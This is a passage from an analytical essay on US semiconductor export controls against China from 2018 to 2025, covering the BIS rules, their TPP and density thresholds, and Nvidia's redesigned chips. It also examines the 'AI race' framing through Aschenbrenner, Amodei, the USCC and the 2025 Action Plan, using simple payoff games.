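If China took greater risks in those years, that would be strong evidence against Doshi. Quiet years would be evidence against *Danger Zone*, but they would not prove Doshi right, because a government that had only ever wanted security would probably keep quiet too. The disagreement between Friedberg and Colby would take a rarer event to settle. The party would have to lose power while China stayed strong. Friedberg would then expect Beijing to become much easier to live with, while Colby would still want to keep the coalition together.

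## Chip controls and the beliefs behind them, 2018 to January 2025

American officials could restrict China's access to chips without first choosing between these accounts of Beijing's aims. The early measures targeted individual Chinese companies, and officials justified them more on grounds related to Iran than on any theory of what China wanted.

### ZTE, Huawei and ASML

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE for seven years. ZTE had admitted illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea, and had then paid bonuses to employees it had promised to discipline. It relied on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump then intervened, complaining that China was losing too many jobs because of the ban, and in July the department lifted it in return for a $1 billion fine and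 new management. Trump is unlikely to have rescued ZTE if he saw it as part of a plan for world supremacy. He used the ban much as he used tariffs, as leverage to trade for something else. But Chinese leaders had seen a single American order nearly close one of their largest technology firms.

Huawei got no such rescue. In May 2019 the department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The official reason was again Iran, because prosecutors had accused Huawei of evading sanctions, but many officials worried more that Beijing could spy through the company's network equipment.

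The listing covered American goods, and foreign goods with a substantial share of American content, but TSMC could still make chips in Taiwan that Huawei had designed. In May 2020 BIS stopped this with a version of the "foreign direct product rule", which extends American export law to goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. Huawei could still buy other firms' standard chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to those too. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or design software, so Washington could block most of the world's supply. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business.

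Washington stopped China from buying ASML's most advanced machines by lobbying rather than by issuing a rule. After SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2018, American officials pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. The Dutch let the export licence lapse in 2019 and have not renewed it. This was broader than the ban on supplying Huawei, which hurts one company. Without these machines, no Chinese factory can easily make the finest circuits for any customer, civilian or military.

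### Sullivan's change of aim

The Biden administration kept these measures and gave them a broader purpose. At a technology summit on 16 September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022).

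Under the old policy, the technology China imported could improve every year as long as America's own did too. The new aim had no natural stopping point, because a lead can always be larger. Sullivan justified it by calling computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" that affect the rest of the economy and the armed forces. He also described a competitor determined to overtake the United States in technology and willing to spend almost without limit. This resembles Doshi's account of Beijing's ambitions, though Sullivan did not say what China would do with a lead.

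He also praised the export controls that the United States and its allies had put on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and had shown that such controls could hurt adversaries as well as prevent harm. Although China, unlike Russia, was not at war, a Chinese official who read the speech and then the new chip rules three weeks later could reasonably have concluded that Washington was preparing to treat the two countries alike.

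Sullivan presented the controls as part of a programme that also included domestic spending. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed that August, provided 52 billion dollars for American chip manufacturing and research, more in real terms than the Manhattan Project cost. The subsidies make sense on almost any view of Beijing's intentions, because an earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips just as a blockade could. The act also contains what Sullivan called guardrails, which bar companies that take the money from certain investments in China.

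### What the October 2022 rule covered

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shifted from targeting mainly named companies to restricting China as a whole. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out four main restrictions.

- Sellers needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them.
- They needed one for many goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defined as a machine that performs at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second within about 1,200 cubic metres.
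- They needed one to equip any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. American citizens, residents and companies needed one even to help such a factory with entirely foreign goods.
- For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, among them supercomputing centres and the surveillance firms SenseTime and Megvii, BIS extended the controls to more foreign-made goods.

BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The main exception was applications for chip factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries, which BIS reviewed case by case.

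The reasons given in the rule are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. It also noted that Beijing had announced its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. It justified covering civilian buyers by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research. If an American engineer cannot tell which Chinese factory will supply a missile programme, a rule that covers only known military customers will miss many such suppliers. Sullivan later made the same argument in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that China has no meaningful separation between the civilian and military realms.

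This is a fair reason to distrust a buyer's assurances, but military-civil fusion is Beijing's goal for its industry, and it is far from clear that every civilian firm already shares its work with the army. Under the rule, a Chinese hospital that wanted AI chips to read scans faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

### The chips that Nvidia redesigned

An AI chip needed a licence under the 2022 rule only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

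The second test mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep sharing their results. The two limits closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

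The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links between chips and leaving the processor alone. It sold China the A800, an A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a version of the more powerful H100 with slower links. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips communicate less. By late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware, Chinese developers were training models on the H800 without significant problems.

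The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar conclusion. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, it wrote that chips below the old limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It therefore dropped the link-speed test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that measure.

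### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 rule renamed the speed measure total processing performance, or TPP, and defined it more exactly:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A data sheet's figure already includes the doubling, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

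Data sheets can also mislead by listing speeds that the rule doesn't count. The H100 data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but a footnote adds "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The rule counts only calculations without sparsity, so the right figure is about 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Someone who overlooked the footnote would get nearly 32,000. The 8-bit figures also give 15,832, because half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

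TPP alone would leave an obvious way round the rule, because a buyer could replace one forbidden chip with several smaller ones. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip fell into the most restricted class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area, counting only the parts made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but the density would stay at about 19 because the area shrinks in the same proportion. Each piece would therefore still fall into the most restricted class.

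Below that, BIS created a middle tier for chips that a rich buyer could still use to train large systems. It covered data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A seller could export these to China without a licence if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
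|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | None, because of slower links | Licence |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | None, because of slower links | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | None | None |

The A100's density of 6.04 was again just over the limit, which was 5.92. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making special versions for China, because later rules would cover them too.

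Just over three weeks later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia still planned to sell to China and already had samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 limit. Its performance density also had to be below 3.2, and was 2.9 because Nvidia had disabled much of the H100's processor without making it smaller. The same performance on a chip of 740 square millimetres or less would have required notification. The L2's TPP of about 1,544 was just below the lowest limit of 1,600.

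The H20 performs less than a sixth as many calculations per second as the H100, so it is a poor chip for training. But Patel and colleagues found that it was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, which means running a trained model. A chip producing text one word at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and Nvidia had given the H20 faster memory. TPP does not measure memory. The officials who wrote the rule were thinking mainly about who could train the most capable models, and the rule still allowed China to buy a chip that was good at running them.

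### Subsidiaries, smugglers and rented computers

The new thresholds would not have helped much if Chinese firms could buy H100s elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that these firms were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, but would generally approve applications there unless the buyer's parent company was Chinese. It did not yet restrict remote use of the chips, but asked cloud companies for ideas on how to address it.

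BIS also put the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List, which cut them off from foreign factories that use American technology. BIS was now restricting Nvidia's potential competitors as well as its customers. A companion rule extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment. *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington, reports BIS as saying that almost all the added machines were useful only for making logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generations and newer. The rule therefore left China's production of older chips mostly alone.

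Some buyers broke the rules. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites findings that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained some restricted chips through smuggling and rented others through the cloud. It estimates that about 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China.

The controls are probably better at slowing China's commercial AI industry than at keeping chips from its most important military users, although officials justified them mainly on military grounds. A weapons designer such as the nuclear laboratory may need only a few hundred good chips, and a determined state can almost always smuggle that many. A company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands, which are much harder to hide.

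### Memory and factories, December 2024

By 2024 Chinese firms had alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Patel and colleagues had already placed Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC made, between Nvidia's A100 and H100 in performance. But Huawei still depended on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Almost all of it came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

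On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China. It also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls, and put 140 more organisations, mostly Chinese, on the Entity List. Samsung could no longer sell the memory to Huawei, but the rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which contains the same kind of memory.

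Chinese firms had expected these restrictions. Washington had spent months negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make many of the chipmaking machines, and the press had reported the plans. Huawei and others stockpiled Samsung memory, and in the first half of 2024 China bought almost half of ASML's machines by value. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had defended its practice of acting without notice by warning that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, but this time it gave up much of the surprise to get the cooperation of allies.

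The December rule was aimed at China's ability to make its own AI chips, whoever might use them, and is hard to read as a measure against particular weapons. BIS had been open about this aim since 2022, when it wrote that China's ability to produce such chips at home would be contrary to American national security.

### The rest of the world, January 2025

In its last full week, the Biden administration tried to close the remaining routes to China through third countries. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips almost anywhere. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy nearly freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. The rest, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, each got a quota.

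The basic quota for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the quota, and companies that met strict security conditions could build much larger data centres. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without training it.

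Another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with contract factories. In October 2024 analysts had found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Another Chinese designer had apparently placed the order. The rule required factories to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless an approved company had designed it or a trusted company confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion).

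The diffusion rule restricted many countries that nobody considered hostile, so a low opinion of Beijing is not enough to justify it. Its supporters also needed to believe that the location of the world's AI chips over the next few years would matter a great deal. The AI company Anthropic made that argument in a 2025 submission, which estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and said that the first nation to develop it would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls, while Nvidia, which fought the rule, stood to lose sales. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

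### Three purposes and what each assumes about China

The controls served at least three purposes, and the arguments for them rest on different beliefs.

Denying military uses requires the fewest assumptions about China: only that its armed forces would use the chips and that this might one day lead to American or allied deaths. Even a dove can accept that, and the 2019 *Washington Post* letter supported strong defences against China. But this purpose would more easily justify restricting known military buyers and inspecting the others than a ban that covers hospitals.

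To justify slowing China's whole AI sector, a hawk must also believe that Chinese commercial success is itself dangerous. They might believe this because civilian technology reaches the army, because a richer China could coerce its neighbours, or because the party would use AI to tighten its control at home. But if Beijing mainly wants security and prosperity, slowing China's economy harms many Chinese people with little benefit to the United States.

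The case for preserving a lead at a decisive moment depends more on a belief about AI, that the first country to build very capable systems can then pull permanently ahead. It still requires a belief about China, because few Americans would mind if Britain built them first, but that belief can be weaker than Friedberg's or Doshi's. Someone who saw a one in five chance that Beijing would abuse such an advantage might well think that enough to justify preserving the lead.

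The texts of the rules are poor evidence of which purpose came first. American law requires BIS to justify export controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, so officials would have stressed weapons whatever their wider aims. Sullivan's speech and the way the thresholds work over time are better evidence. BIS left the main limit at a TPP of 4,800 as American chips improved. The H100, the best chip of 2022, had 3.3 times the limit, and Nvidia's B200 in 2024, with a TPP of about 36,000, had 7.5 times. If the policy had been to stay two generations ahead, BIS would have raised the limit as new chips came out. As long as China cannot make better chips itself, a fixed limit widens the gap every year without any new decision, which is what Sullivan had asked for.

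The emphasis also changed between the two main rules. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote mostly about supercomputers, nuclear weapons and surveillance. By the 2023 rule, ChatGPT had come out, and BIS gave much more space to "frontier" AI models, which it feared could improve weapons design, military planning and cyber attacks.

### Why different hawks could support the same rule

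Every account of Beijing's aims in the previous section gives some reason to support the October 2022 rule. Colby would want to keep better targeting and planning systems from Chinese forces around Taiwan. Doshi thinks China seeks leadership in AI as part of its bid for first place, so the controls deny it one of its main goals. Friedberg could add that the party uses AI to watch its own people. For Brands and Beckley, the rule would limit what China could do in its most dangerous years. Lighthizer's side could see it as protection for an industry that Beijing intends to take over.

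The hawks would disagree about what should happen next. If Beijing offered to buy $100 billion of American goods in return for H100s, some economic hawks might well accept, as Trump had accepted a settlement over ZTE. Friedberg would see the deal as the party buying the means to strengthen its rule. If Huawei learned to mass-produce a chip as good as the H20, an economic hawk would want Nvidia to sell the H20 and take the revenue. Colby would care little about the sale unless it improved China's forces. Doshi would have more reason to refuse, since even an ordinary chip adds to China's total compute if Chinese factories cannot meet demand.

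If China is a peaking power, as Brands and Beckley argue, a sudden technology embargo would weaken it but could also give its leaders a reason to hurry, by adding to their sense that time is running out. The oil embargo of 1941 had much the same effect in Japan. Doshi's account does not raise this worry.

The controls therefore had broad support, but their supporters had never agreed on what would count as success. They could agree to restrict the H100 in 2022, when China had nothing comparable and the cost to American firms seemed bearable.

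### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

The most common objection to the controls is that they help Beijing replace foreign suppliers with Chinese ones, as it already wanted to do. Before 2019 Huawei bought its best chips from TSMC, and Chinese chip factories bought American machines, because both were better than anything made in China. Beijing could subsidise domestic suppliers but had trouble persuading companies to use them. Once the controls made foreign supplies unreliable, the companies had a strong reason of their own to pay for worse Chinese products and help improve them.

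Engelke and Weinstein (2023) make a version of this argument in *Assessing China's approach to technological competition with the United States*, a memo based on a workshop of experts and officials. They think China's stronger recent emphasis on making its own chips is "almost certainly" a result of the American restrictions. They also warn that past unilateral controls eventually failed because foreign competitors took the lost sales and advanced technology became common over time.

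Defenders of the controls reply that self-sufficiency was already Chinese policy. Beijing set a target for its chip industry in 2014, four years before the ban on ZTE. Engelke and Weinstein themselves say that chips had been a priority for more than a decade, and they trace early forms of military-civil fusion to the 1980s. Defenders therefore argue that Beijing would have replaced its foreign suppliers as soon as it could, and that selling freely would have earned America money for a few more years while helping China catch up.

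The reply is right about Beijing's goal but does not fully answer the point about companies. A plan that firms follow reluctantly usually advances more slowly than one on which their survival depends. But the equipment restrictions also make the plan much harder to carry out. China now has more determination but worse equipment, and neither side can show from first principles which matters more. In early 2023 Engelke and Weinstein described the results of the self-sufficiency drive as limited. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, a think-tank paper that favours tighter controls, quotes the head of the Chinese AI firm DeepSeek as saying that its problem was chip bans, not money. This suggests that the controls were hurting the company, though such pressure also gives a company more reason to buy from Huawei.

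The case for controls depends largely on when the contest will be decided. Suppose, for illustration, that China would have matched the best foreign chips in 2040 without controls, and that with controls it does so in 2035 but is much weaker until then. Someone who expects AI to decide the contest by 2030 should accept that outcome. Someone who, like Doshi, expects the contest to last until 2049 would gain ten years of greater advantage, then face a fully independent China five years early. The objection is therefore much weaker against the third purpose, preserving a lead at a decisive moment, than against a general wish to stay ahead.

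Critics also object that the controls confirm Beijing's fear of containment. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". American officials answered that they were protecting a "small yard" of sensitive technologies with a "high fence". Most trade did continue, and the two countries exchanged a record $690 billion of goods in 2022. But each new rule covered more technology, and officials in Beijing could not know where the controls would stop, since Sullivan's aim set no limit.

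China's first response was milder than many had feared. It complained to the World Trade Organization, looked for ways around the rules and spent more on its own industry. Engelke and Weinstein noted that it had avoided retaliating in kind and had not shut the biggest American companies out of its market. The day after the December 2024 rule, however, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. A hawk could say that Beijing had always meant to restrict exports in this way and had waited until it was ready, but Beijing could equally have learned from the American example.

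## The idea of an AI race, 2017 to 2025

Chip controls make the most sense to someone who thinks AI will soon decide the contest with China. Americans began calling AI a race between the two countries in 2017, five years before the October 2022 chip rule. At first they mostly meant a contest for industry and prestige. By 2024 some meant a race to build an AI so capable that whoever had it first would win permanently.

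### China's plan of 2017 and its American readers

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a Google program, beat China's best player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators call the defeat a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). That wording became famous in Washington, but the weaker "a major centre" would also be a defensible translation, because Chinese has no articles and the word for "primary" can also mean "major".

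Most kinds of hawk could find support for their views in the plan. The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage", called AI a new focus of international competition, and told military and civilian researchers to share their results. It also hoped AI would detect changes in the public mood early enough to preserve social stability, which fits Friedberg's picture of a party that worries about its rule. But many of the targets were industrial, such as growing the core AI industry from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. The drafters admitted that China lacked high-end chips, core algorithms and enough top researchers. They wrote that the main developed countries had already made AI a national strategy, so they apparently thought they were joining a contest that others had started.

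Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) described a bureaucracy "lurching into motion" behind them. Treating the government's plan as the start of a centrally directed campaign therefore gets the order of events partly wrong.

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Americans often quoted him alongside the Chinese plan, although he was not speaking for China. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. Writers who took this view generally assumed that a government that wants to lead in AI also wants to use it to dominate others. That may be true of Beijing, but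 the plan is weak evidence for it, because more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes by 2019, and most of them also hoped to lead in some area.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz raised a different objection in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018). He wrote that AI resembles the combustion engine or electricity more than a weapon, so many countries would compete over its many uses, rather than two countries competing in a single race. The objection works well against most of what people meant by an AI race in 2018, but it assumes that no single AI system will matter much more than the rest.

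### Aschenbrenner and the race to superintelligence

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected that as early as 2027 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. He thought superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would soon follow because AGI systems could do AI research themselves.

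In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or two could then give a country as large a technological advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks in that war and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could probably even find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, for instance by tracking submarines with better sensors. If so, that would weaken the argument of defensive realists such as Glaser, who count on nuclear deterrence to keep the United States secure while China grows.

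Aschenbrenner thought China was behind but could catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing its technology. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could already make chips of roughly the A100's generation. American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could take the key algorithms, or even the finished models.

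He is much less certain about what Beijing wants, writing "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" before listing the camps in Xinjiang, the crushing of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. He allows that the party might decide that AI threatens its own rule and stifle it, but he advises planning for a full Chinese effort once the party "wakes up" to AGI. Like Colby in his argument about Asia, he treats a hard line as insurance against a government whose plans nobody can be sure of.

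The phrase "wakes up" makes Aschenbrenner's forecast hard to test, because if Beijing doesn't start a crash programme, he can say that it has not woken up yet. His claim about the value of a lead is also uncertain. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not turn that into permanent dominance. Aschenbrenner could answer that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help to design better versions of itself. His case therefore depends mostly on how fast AI can improve itself, and knowing more about China would not settle that.

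He wants the democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years and then offer Beijing a deal in which they share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. I find no good reason in the essay to think Beijing would wait for the offer.

Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes at that stage, and a government about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have more reason to gamble than Japan did in 1941. Lawfare pointed out that he was also raising an investment fund around his forecast. That financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

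### Why the size of the prize matters

A simple game shows how much depends on whether the winner takes everything. It is like the earlier calculation about restraint, except that a race carries a larger penalty. Two governments can each hold back or race, and the invented numbers below are what each result is worth to one of them.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
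| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the other side races, then

value of holding back = 4(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 4 − 4*q*

value of racing = 3(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 3 − 2*q*

Holding back is better whenever *q* is below one half. An American official who puts the chance of a Chinese race at 30 percent should expect a payoff of 2.8 from holding back and 2.4 from racing. At 70 percent, holding back yields 1.2 and racing 1.6, so the official should race. The decision in this game depends on beliefs about Beijing, so good intelligence or credible reassurance could change it.

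If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner gains a lasting advantage over everyone else, the value of racing becomes 5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*. This is 1 more than the value of holding back, whatever *q* is. Aschenbrenner does not need to know the party's intentions in this game, so he can admit that he doesn't. Both governments race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. Reassurance cannot change this, so they would need an agreement they could enforce or a reason to think the prize was smaller.

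In the second game, beliefs about Beijing still affect the zero, which is the value of holding back while the other side wins. If the rival were Britain, an American might raise that value to 3. Holding back would then be worth 4 − *q* and would beat racing whenever *q* was above one third, since America could let the British bear the cost. The danger of the technology also matters, because racing together could be worth −1 instead of 1 if the two governments might lose control of their AI systems. Racing would then be worth 5 − 6*q*, and a government that thought its rival would probably race would do better to hold back. That conclusion holds only for someone who thinks a disaster for both countries would be worse than a Chinese victory. Aschenbrenner fears both, which is why he wants a lead long enough to slow down in.

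### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. All 12 members, including Aaron Friedberg, approved the report, which listed this recommendation first. They wanted Congress to offer AI and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

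The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took Beijing's aims as settled, writing of "its goal of displacing the United States as the leading global power". This is close to Doshi's view. But in its chapter on technology, the Commission also traced China's long pursuit of new technology to fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers. Beijing may well have both motives. These motives matter for the first game because a frightened government might hold back if it felt safer.

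The same chapter gives plenty of evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, including the 2017 plan, work on autonomous weapons, and more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014. It also says that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. None of this shows a Chinese programme to build AGI before anyone else. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for such a race "threadbare", and that criticism is fair. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, defended the recommendation by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. This argument is about the prize, so it belongs to the second game and depends little on evidence about China.

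The comparison with the Manhattan Project is awkward for both sides. Scientists urged the American government to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. The German army had given up hope of a quick bomb in 1942, but the Americans did not learn this until late 1944. A defender of the commission can say that the fear was reasonable at the time and that underestimating Germany could have been catastrophic. A critic can point out that the project continued after Germany was out of the race, and that Soviet spies stole its designs before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

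### DeepSeek's R1 and Amodei's reply

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and let anyone download its weights. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Seven months earlier Aschenbrenner had ranked Chinese models with those of second-tier American laboratories. R1 made the idea of a race much easier to believe because the United States now had a visible Chinese competitor.

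Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought many people had misread DeepSeek's results. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, came out roughly a year after comparable American models and was about a factor of two behind the best of them, by an estimate he considered generous to DeepSeek. A training cost about eight times lower than theirs (4 × 2) would therefore have been normal. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training at about $6 million, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote that the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

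DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, so its success did not show that chips had stopped mattering. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Both the United States and China would have such systems if China got that many chips; otherwise the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a while, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

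Amodei assumed slightly more about Beijing than Aschenbrenner did. He described DeepSeek's researchers as curious people who wanted to make useful technology, not as adversaries. But he worried that they answered to an authoritarian government that had behaved aggressively abroad and would be less restrained if it matched America in AI. He also thought China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, so that even equality in AI might end in Chinese dominance. This last claim was about what the Chinese system could do, and he offered little evidence for it in the essay. The United States spends far more on its armed forces than China does by most estimates, and its AI companies also sell to the Pentagon.

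Amodei's remedy is to keep the chips from China, so that Beijing's intentions matter less, whichever game the two countries are playing. He says the aim is to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, but the same chips serve both purposes. But a Chinese official who read that America should use a temporary lead to gain "a durable advantage" would have good reason to raise their own estimate of *q*.

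### The White House plan to win

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its opening, quoted by Asia Times, says that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told reporters much the same, according to AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025).

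The prize in this race is different from Aschenbrenner's. According to the administration's website for the *AI Action Plan*, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. This resembles companies competing for customers, and a country can come second in such a contest and still do well, as Europe did with software. The space race is an odd precedent, because the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon and remained a superpower for two more decades. With this prize, racing alone might be worth 3 or 5, depending on how far standards lock customers in.

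The plan therefore needs to assume only that Beijing wants Chinese technology to become the world's standard, and Chinese industrial policy supports that assumption well. Many of the plan's measures would make sense without a race. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) names slow adoption by large organisations as the main bottleneck, and proposes test sites, training for workers and research on why AI models behave as they do. It also tells officials to test Chinese models for party talking points and to collect more intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Collecting that intelligence is an inexpensive way to improve a guess about *q*, and its inclusion in the plan suggests that officials did not think they already had a good one.

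Three days later Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This served Beijing's interests, since China had the most to lose from American chip controls, but it did not change the contest between the two countries.

### Whether China is racing for general AI

Sixteen months after calling for a Manhattan Project, the commission published *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), which gives a rather different picture of Chinese strategy. The paper describes a government that wants AI in factories, hospitals and public offices, and expects to take the lead through wide use instead of a single breakthrough. The State Council made this its central AI policy in August 2025 with the "AI Plus" initiative. Its best-known targets are for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent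 by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In April 2025, Xi had told the Politburo that AI development should be oriented towards applications.

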